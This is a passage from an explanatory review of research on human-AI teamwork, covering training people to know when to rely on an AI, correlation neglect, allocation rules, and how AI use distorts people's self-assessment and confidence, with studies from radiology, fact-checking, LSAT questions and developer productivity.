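| Of these, 25 who did not | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

The two groups did about equally well overall, although the taught workers had to decide without seeing the AI's answers. Half of the taught workers worked out that the AI was good or bad at particular topics. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, irrelevant, or about the type of question. A third group studied examples chosen by an older method and did not see the contrasting pairs, and only 14 of its 50 workers wrote the right rules.

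Workers who wrote the right rules scored about 9 points higher than those who didn't, but they may also have been more attentive or better readers. They were still poor at delegating. They scored 53.4 on the questions they delegated, which is not clearly better than the 46.7 expected from delegating at random, given that the AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions. They would have scored 100 by delegating only on the AI's good topics. Some of these workers evidently did not follow their own rules, or could not tell which rule applied.

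The simulated AI also made the test unusually easy, since no real AI is always right on one topic and always wrong on another. Mozannar and colleagues chose a simulated AI after finding that a leading model for this task had only a few small areas of error, which would have been hard to teach.

### Describing the AI's errors in words

Because half of the workers had failed to put the lesson into words, the next version supplied the words for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, produce these rules automatically in five steps:

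1. Record how people answer a set of cases without the AI, and when they use the AI if they have it.
2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together.
3. Search for a region of similar cases where using or ignoring the AI would prevent the most errors, compared with what people already do. The region can't be too large or too small, and the same choice should be best for most cases in it.
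4. Give a language model examples from inside and outside the region, and ask it to describe what sets the region apart.
5. Find the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. Add both to the examples, ask for a new description, and repeat.

In one example, a region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway and the darkness but not the absence of cars, because the image captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The search then found a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

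The third step is the main way the method differs from listing an AI's weaknesses. If people already rightly ignore the AI on blurry pictures, a rule about blurry pictures prevents no errors, so the method leaves it out.

Users then take a lesson on each region. They try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and read the region's description, which comes with a recommendation and the human and AI accuracy there. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end, they repeat any lesson whose example they got wrong.

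Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, about 50 people per condition each looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred pictures of roads, with help from an image-recognition network. In the other, people answered 15 multiple-choice questions per condition from the MMLU test and saw GPT-3.5's answers with one-sentence explanations. Everyone first saw a card with general information about the AI, including its average accuracy and its accuracy on a few kinds of cases.

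| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Human alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Human with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Human with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Human with AI, no lessons, recommendations during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic light task, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who took the lessons also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. Showing the recommendations during the task as well brought no further benefit.

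It is less clear that the descriptions were responsible. Another group practised on examples from regions found by a different method and were told only whether they and the AI had been right. They averaged 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no lessons, but only about 1.2 standard errors below the 82.6% of people who took the full lessons. Much of the benefit could have come from practising on selected examples with feedback.

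The regions themselves may also be inaccurate. In a separate test, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AI systems with known strengths and weaknesses, and checked whether the method could recover them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for the road images and 0.17 for MMLU. It did somewhat better on a second measure, and its regions can still be useful without matching the true ones. But the descriptions of those regions may not capture why the AI fails.

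Lessons made no difference on MMLU. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, and that its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already helped people see when not to trust it. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so an ordinary user would now have even less to add on questions like these.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends limiting descriptions to common behaviors or those with the most serious consequences. The descriptions should be short and easy to remember, and should help people decide whether to rely on the AI and what to do instead if it is wrong.

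The card in the traffic light task partly failed this test. According to the card, the network was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 86% of images with none. To use these figures, people would already have to know whether the image contained a traffic light, which was the question they were trying to answer. The card's figures for images without cars or with few pedestrians were easier to use.

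### What each method requires and changes

The methods require different data. Comparing scores requires only a set of cases with known answers that both the person and the AI have attempted, sorted into types that people can recognise. Confidence training needs no data on the AI, and thinking of reasons you might be wrong doesn't even need correct answers. Lessons about errors need the most data, because they depend on where people and the AI differ. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' simulations, untaught users fell 16.7 points short of the best possible delegation. Taught users fell 13.5 points short when the teacher had no data on their accuracy for each kind of case, and 6.4 points short when it did.

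They also correct different beliefs. In the A/B example, R was 95% confident on type A and 85% on type B, and so kept every case. Confidence training that lowered these figures to the true 90% and 50% would lead R to delegate type B, raising joint accuracy from 70% to 85%. The same training would not help Q, who was slightly miscalibrated but already assigned every case correctly. Nor would training that corrected only average confidence help P, who was 70% confident on every case. P needs to learn that there are two types, and could do so from separate scores or a description.

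If Q works with the AI that is even worse at type B, only information about the AI will help. A score comparison would be enough if someone had already sorted the cases into types A and B. If nobody knew that these types mattered, the teacher would first have to find them, as Mozannar and colleagues try to do.

None of these experiments tested people again on a later day, so how long the effects last is unknown. The students who judged moving dots did ask for help on more of the hard cases as the last experiment went on, but they were reminded of their scores after every block. Even if people remember a lesson, an update to the AI can make it wrong. Repeating a score comparison after an update takes fairly little effort, whereas finding regions and descriptions again requires a new search. What people have learned about their own accuracy remains useful with the new version, unless their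 skill has changed.

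## Why accurate beliefs do not always raise joint accuracy

Even if training teaches a person how often they and the AI are right on each type of case, they still have to act on this knowledge. In the A/B example, if someone knows that the AI is better at type B but still handles 30% of those cases themselves, the team gets 80.5% of all cases right instead of 85%.

People who see the AI's answer before deciding also need to know how much it rests on the same evidence as their own answer, which they can't learn from accuracy figures.

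### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient before anyone consults the AI, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI flags the patient too, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83%. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way and always flags the same patients as the doctor, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will then greatly overestimate the chance of disease, despite knowing both error rates exactly.

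Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, who give the figures for independent errors, work out when it prevents complementarity. In their model, a person estimates a quantity with the help of an AI's estimate. The precision of each party's information is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher number means better information. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person knows both precisions but combines the estimates as if λ were zero. Their average squared error is then

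error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the human's and the AI's information, and τ₀ is the precision of the prior information they share. The first term is the error the person would make if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

Complementarity requires the AI to add enough new information to outweigh the double counting, without being so accurate that the person would do better to adopt its estimate unchanged. Even a weak AI helps if less than half of its information overlaps with the person's, but a weak AI makes the person less accurate if more than half does. When the overlap exceeds a higher limit, which depends on how much the person knows, complementarity is impossible however good the AI is.

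In one of Amin and colleagues' cases, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 67%. By their formulas, complementarity then occurs only if the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10. The table gives the average squared error for an AI below, within and above this range.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
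| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

In every row, a person who allowed for the overlap would be more accurate than either party alone. If the overlap were above 75% and the precisions stayed the same, ignoring it would never let a person outperform both.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI learns more from the same kinds of sources, so a steadily improving AI will eventually pass the point where such a person can contribute. The result applies to an idealised person who makes only one mistake. Researchers have not yet measured the overlap in real tasks, and it could fall if the AI gained access to information that people lack.

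### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Radiologists and image-recognition systems look at the same X-rays, so their information should overlap considerably. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. In some parts of the experiment, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from a 2019 neural network called CheXpert, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five specialists.

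The AI system CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their estimates about 18% closer to its own. Radiologists did better with the predictions when the AI gave a condition a low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects cancelled out.

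A general lack of knowledge about the AI probably doesn't explain this. Before starting, the radiologists had read how its accuracy compared with other radiologists' and had seen its output for 50 patients. Only 16% later said they thought it was inaccurate.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the estimates that radiologists gave for the same patients with and without the AI:

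log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own information. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it treated the AI's information as independent of the radiologist's. With b = 0.26, AI evidence that would multiply the odds by 10 if it were independent multiplied them by only about 1.8.

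The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and also ignored the overlap. Giving it too little weight wastes useful information but can't by itself make decisions worse, because someone who makes only this mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough.

Someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, this is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives 60% to patients with similar shadows, the 30% should reassure them. In the experiment, when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

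The equation describes how radiologists behaved but not why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. In the second case, better information about the AI could still help.

The radiologists as a group gained nothing from the AI, but about 48% of them did improve with it. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

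### Giving the AI the same weight every time

People can also lose accuracy by treating every case alike. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a bias they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

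Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager forecasts 140 for each. She has no special knowledge of the first product, which sells 100. She knows about a planned promotion for the second, which sells 140. If she splits the difference, she forecasts 120 both times and is off by 20 units on each. A different weight wouldn't reduce her total error, because it would lower the error on one product by as much as it raised the error on the other. She would have been exactly right on both if she had used the algorithm's forecast for the first product and her own for the second.

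Donahue and colleagues proved this limit on fixed weights. Averaging helps when one party guesses too high and the other too low, so a fixed weight can be a reasonable choice. But it doesn't use what the manager knows about when she has something to add. She may know that the promotion gives her an advantage and still forecast 120.

### Beliefs that hardly move

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) examined how people revise a belief after a short recommendation from an AI. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people receive.) They showed 377 people in the United States the 160 photographs that Caplin and colleagues had used. For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI judged the person "more likely" to be over or under 21, and could then revise their answer.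 The AI was an age-estimation network from 2018. Participants did not learn the correct ages during the task.

Participants were right on 61.8% of photographs before seeing the AI's verdict and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI was right on 76.3%. They left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, and neither their accuracy nor the way they revised their estimates changed noticeably over the experiment.

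Telling about half of the participants that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time made little difference to their estimates of its accuracy. Their final estimates averaged 68%, compared with 67% among participants who weren't told, and both groups revised their estimates in much the same way.

Kovach and colleagues found that a rule called weighted inertial updating described the average revisions better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. If the AI agrees with a person, their belief stays the same. If it disagrees, then

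new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × 50%

The idea is that people look for the smallest change that would make their belief compatible with the AI's verdict, which is a move to 50%, and then go only part of the way. The best estimate of w, the weight on their original belief, was 0.44. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a person was over 21 would therefore move to about 32% if the AI disagreed.

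If people followed this rule exactly, they would never reverse their answers, because their revised estimates would always stop short of 50%. Some participants must have changed their minds, since accuracy rose by more than 4 points. But participants seem to have revised their estimates least when the AI could have helped most. When the AI's verdict was "over 21", estimates between 40% and 50% rose by about 8 points on average. If the AI's information was independent of the participant's, Bayes' rule with the AI's true error rates would have raised an estimate of 45% to 69%. People who had been nearly certain made the largest revisions. Among those whose estimates were 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to about 32%, which still means "under 21".

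Participants in this experiment somewhat underestimated the AI, and many may have overestimated themselves, as people did in Caplin and colleagues' experiment with the same photographs. We therefore can't conclude that these participants held accurate beliefs and failed to act on them. But this experiment does show that telling people an AI's accuracy may change neither their beliefs about it nor how they respond to it.

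### When the AI is far ahead

How much these mistakes reduce joint accuracy depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, had volunteers judge from video clips whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or blocked, with advice from a simulated AI. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy. Highly skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow the advice. Results varied most among people who were about as accurate as the AI, some of whom did worse with its help. As AI systems improve, more people are, like the novices, less accurate than the AI.

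Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested people in this position in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). They collected 1,886 questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and the detection of deception, and gave them to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 questions in the main test, while the most common human answer was right on 49.9%.

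People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. These figures imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. A checker who replaced the AI's answer with their own at every disagreement would correct about 9 answers in every 100 and introduce about 28 errors. To improve on the AI, they would have to be about three times as likely to override it when only they were right as when only the AI was right.

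The researchers then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on these 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, which was not a statistically significant increase.

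Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to over-reliance. They also found that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. But participants did no worse on questions the AI got wrong than they had without help, and with so few questions, the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The result is good evidence that people picked up correct answers from the AI, but weaker evidence that seeing its answers made them less critical.

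Showing people an AI's answer and its reasoning does not seem to be enough for them to find its mistakes. They probably need something the AI didn't use, such as the original source or a separate test of the result. Dividing the work into smaller questions and asking people to answer the ones the AI was unsure about raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference in detecting deception. In the deception task, the AI's smaller questions covered the topic of each conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the other party was behaving suspiciously.

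People had the most to contribute in detecting deception. On one set of conversations, they were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. People noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats.

Xu and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The participants were not experts, and experts might do much better on the specialist questions. The study tried only one version of each kind of assistance and used only one model, whose training data may have included some of the questions. Newer models are also considerably stronger than GPT-5-mini, so people without special expertise probably have even less to add on questions like these.

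People who check an AI's work may also disagree with it less over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, but they may also have had less time to disagree, because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too broad a measure to show whether they were rejecting the right findings.

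### Letting the system allocate cases

If people are this bad at combining an AI's answers with their own, the system could decide who handles each case, and people would not need to learn where they add value. Fügener and colleagues' image classifier did much better when it passed the images it was uncertain about to people than when people chose which images to delegate.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, offer a general method for yes-or-no questions and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and could search the web. They also saw the probability that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave to each statement being true. From their answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability of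 x. The rule is then to let the AI decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and to give the statement to a person otherwise. The left-hand side is how often the AI's preferred answer is right, provided that its probabilities are calibrated. For example, if people are right on 88% of the statements for which the AI gives 95%, the AI should decide those. If they are right on 70% of the statements for which it gives 55%, they should.

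In a second experiment, this rule was significantly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received barely improved accuracy, so nearly all the benefit came from assigning each statement to the right party. The radiology study similarly concluded that most patients should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

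The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, but they relied too little on the AI when its confidence was high. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute this almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, not to doubts about the AI. Better self-knowledge might therefore have helped them, but they did not need it under the allocation rule.

The rule works only if the AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, and the best allocation rule raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. The study was far too small to confirm an effect of that size. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors. Allocation also matters less as the AI improves. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated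 their calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the rule still assigned some statements to people, but the best arrangement was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

V(x) is also an average over many people, so the basic rule treats beginners and experts alike. More than a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than CheXpert, and a rule based on the average radiologist would take away some cases that these radiologists should keep. Adapting the rule to each person requires a record of their unaided answers, which few organisations have. *Who Should I Trust* tried to address this by estimating each person's chance of being right on each case, but some users distrusted the estimates. People with accurate self-knowledge could supply some of the missing information, and Caplin and colleagues' estimates suggest that less accurate people would gain most from such self-knowledge.

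Accountability is another obstacle. Most AI tools that US regulators have approved for clinical decisions support a doctor rather than act alone. Where a person must make the final decision, the system can advise but cannot allocate decisions. The fact-checking study found that people in that situation did best when they saw the AI's probability, and about as well when they saw a three-level signal ("likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true"). They still had to judge when to follow the AI, which allocation was meant to make unnecessary.

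Finally, an allocation rule is based on past cases. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, the AI may become confidently wrong about its images, and the system will keep assigning those cases to the AI until someone discovers the errors. Developers can correct the AI's probabilities for gradual changes, but only after they have collected enough cases with known answers. A person who knew the AI's limits might notice the problem sooner, though none of these experiments tested that. But people can't notice errors in cases they never see, so an organisation could send them a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone.

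## How working with AI distorts self-assessment

People who use an AI for most of their work mostly see joint results, such as a finished report or a score that they and the AI earned together. If they judge their ability from these results, they may credit themselves with work the AI did. They may also fail to notice when the AI made a result worse, because they never see how the same case would have gone without it.

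The same joint score is compatible with very different abilities, as these three invented people show:

| How the person uses the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it on type B cases only | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Always follows it | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Never follows it | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The first is the person in the A/B example. If they take 85% as their own accuracy, they will think they are better than the AI and stop following it, so joint accuracy will fall to 70%.

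Researchers have asked people how well they did with an AI, how well they would do without it, and how much it helped. People can be wrong about any of these, but only an inflated view of their unaided ability would mean they are taking credit for the AI's work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* proposes that this is common because people infer their ability from the quality of what they produce. The paper synthesizes earlier research rather than running a new test, and its explanation only partly fits the data from its central study.

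### Test scores with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least one message about each question. They got about 13 right on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people in an earlier study who answered the same questions without AI.

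The participants thought they had got about 17 right. Their answers to two other questions suggest why:

| | Average estimate after the test | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT's score by itself | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Own score without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 (comparison group) |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated the joint score. Their estimate of what they would have scored alone was 11.6 both before and after the test. If they had credited themselves with ChatGPT's share, this figure should have risen. They seem instead to have trusted ChatGPT too much, and 59% described relying on it heavily. (The estimates of ChatGPT's score vary so widely that some must have exceeded the maximum of 20. But the averages were similar, at 17.7 and 18.0, in the two groups of participants where the spread gives no sign of this.)

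It is also doubtful that using AI made people overestimate themselves more. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately. The 245 people with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6, so both groups overestimated by almost 4 points. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. The second experiment is the better test because the first took its comparison group, which had overestimated less, from a different study.

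Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI use eliminated the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who do badly overestimate themselves most and people who do well underestimate themselves. In their model, a person with skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the questions right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The person's own estimate is

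estimated share = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The bias, b, raises everyone's estimate. When σ is above 1, estimates vary less than actual scores, which produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In the first experiment, σ was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it. In the second, it was 1.53 and 1.13, with more uncertainty. The fitted values imply these estimates for someone who gets 50% or 80% of the questions right:

| Actual share right | First experiment: no AI | With ChatGPT | Second experiment: no AI | With ChatGPT |
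|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 90% |

In the first experiment, the pattern disappeared because strong performers became overconfident too, not because weak performers became more accurate. In the second, ChatGPT made much less difference.

ChatGPT may also have hidden the pattern by making people's scores more alike. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. When many people copy answers from the same model, small differences in their scores probably reflect chance variation in its answers more than differences in skill. The raw scores still showed some of the usual pattern, since the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

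People who reported more technical understanding of AI were slightly worse at estimating their scores. Reported understanding had a correlation of about 0.2 with overestimation in both experiments, explaining about 4% of the variation. Correlations with the other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, were weaker. Participants rated their own literacy, so people who tend to rate themselves generously may have done so on both measures, whatever they knew about AI.

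### Playing alone after getting help

Researchers can test whether people take credit for an AI's work by asking them to work with it first and then without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with advice from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and then played two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three endings alone. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the best next move each time so it could give good advice.

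In the first game, people with the AI finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, they had only 0.25 more discs on average, which was not significant. Yet they rated their success in those games higher, at 2.95 out of 7 compared with 2.51.

Participants may have carried over some of the credit for the first game, but there are other explanations. A rating of success is not an estimate of ability, and people who had just done badly alone may have judged their later play more harshly. Some participants clearly noticed the difference when the AI was gone. One, who had won the first game by asking the AI only where to move, mostly with just "now?", rated their success at 6 after that game and at 1 after playing alone.

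The joint result in the first game was also a misleading guide to how well someone played Othello alone. Among the 97 people who finished every game, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. People who often asked for the best move did well with help and badly alone, while those who explained their own thinking did better alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues did not control how people used the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for moves made anyone a worse player.

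### Time and effort

People may also misjudge how much an AI helps them. In May 2026, *The efficiency-gain illusion* reported three experiments with 2,691 people in total, on tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI 33% of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47% of the time. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The groups were different people, so the experiment can't show how wrong any individual was about their own habits, and stating a preference is not quite the same as predicting what you will do with a chatbot open.

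A second experiment compared predictions of time and effort with what happened:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort saved by AI, on a 7-point scale | 0.90 points | 0.62 points |

AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, and on the easier tasks it made people about 10 seconds slower. People accurately predicted how long they would take without AI but badly underestimated how long they would take with it. Just writing the prompts took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people expected the whole task to take.

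A little experience with AI made the problem worse. In the third experiment, people who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later, easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster. Because they had done each task only once, they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI.

Professionals have made a similar mistake on work they knew well. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tools included Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, and Anthropic's Claude. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026). Afterwards, they believed AI had made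 them 20% faster, the blogger Philipp Dubach reports. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers expected to take 76 minutes with it. They later believed they had taken about 80 minutes, but they had actually taken about 119. Months of work barely changed their estimate. Each developer did each task only once, so none of them saw the same task both with and without AI.

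The slowdown result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

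The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

We don't know whether developers now judge the benefit more accurately. If the ten who returned still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would be about right, but only because the tools had improved. They may instead have raised their estimates as the tools got better, and METR still warns that reports of very large gains can be unreliable.

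Estimates of how much AI helps also go out of date quickly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps. But it suggests that a developer who measured the benefit of AI with last year's model could now be underestimating it.

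### Confidence that follows the AI's

An AI can affect people's confidence in their own answers without changing their ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside a random forest model and another 40 alone. In the middle stage, they gave each answer and their confidence in it before seeing the model's answer and confidence. The model was right on 80% of those cases and its average confidence was 80.4%, while people working alone were right on about 64%.

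People's average confidence moved closer to the model's 80.4% while they worked with it, and was still closer than at the start after they went back to working alone. Their accuracy did not change. While working with the model, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving towards its level made their calibration worse. More accurate people had been slightly more confident at first (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared in the later stages. If everyone's confidence drifts towards the AI's, teams can no longer use it to choose who should decide which cases.

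However, the experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without AI, and every participant saw a model with the same average confidence. People's confidence might have drifted towards 80% with practice, even without AI. Researchers could test this by showing one group a model that is 60% confident and another group a model that is 90% confident, then checking whether the two groups' own confidence moves in different directions.

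Something similar may happen to doctors in training. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations and used a standard five-category scale (BI-RADS) to rate how suspicious each breast looked. Four weeks later, they reviewed their ratings after seeing the output of BreastView, a commercial AI system. They changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%.

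Exact agreement with a panel of experts hardly changed, rising from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence, and they attributed 83% of these changes to trusting the AI over their initial judgment. But no group reviewed its ratings without AI, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from looking at the images again.

Higher confidence may also have been partly justified. When a reasonably accurate AI agrees with a resident, the reading is more likely to be right, unless the AI merely repeats the same evidence. The residents also caught 82% of the cases that the experts placed in the two most suspicious categories, up from 72%. The danger is that residents may come to feel equally sure when they read without the AI, a possibility that Cîrlig and colleagues did not test.

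### Feedback on joint and unaided work

Feedback could correct these errors or cause them, depending on what it measures. If the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study had learned that they scored 13 with ChatGPT, they could have corrected their estimate of 17, but they still would not have known how much of the 13 was their own work.

In the A/B example, accurate feedback on the joint score could make a good team worse. Suppose a person correctly estimates their own accuracy at 70% and gives that estimate the same weight as 10 observed results. They then work with the AI and learn that 85 of 100 final decisions were right. If they treat these results as a measure of their own accuracy, the beta-binomial model raises their estimate to (7 + 85) / 110, or about 84%. This is above the AI's 75%, so they start handling every case themselves, and joint accuracy falls from 85% to 70%.

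Feedback on unaided work would not have this effect. If the same person answered 50 cases of each type alone and learned that they got 45 A cases and 25 B cases right, they would estimate their accuracy at about 87% on A and 53% on B. They would still keep A and delegate B.

No experiment seems to have compared feedback on joint performance with feedback on unaided performance. In a direct test, some people would see only their joint score with the AI, and others only the score of their unaided answers. Both groups would then estimate how well they would do alone and choose which cases to handle themselves instead of giving to the AI.

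The closest evidence comes from Li, Yang and colleagues, who gave half of their participants feedback after each prediction. With feedback, people's confidence moved less towards the model's, and by the final stage it was no longer significantly closer to the model's than at the start. But in the middle stage, participants learned whether their own answer was right, whether the model's was and, in most versions of the experiment, whether the final decision was. Any of these could have caused the change. Li, Yang and colleagues also measured the effect as the gap between people's confidence and the model's, so it is unclear whether feedback brought people's confidence closer to their own accuracy.

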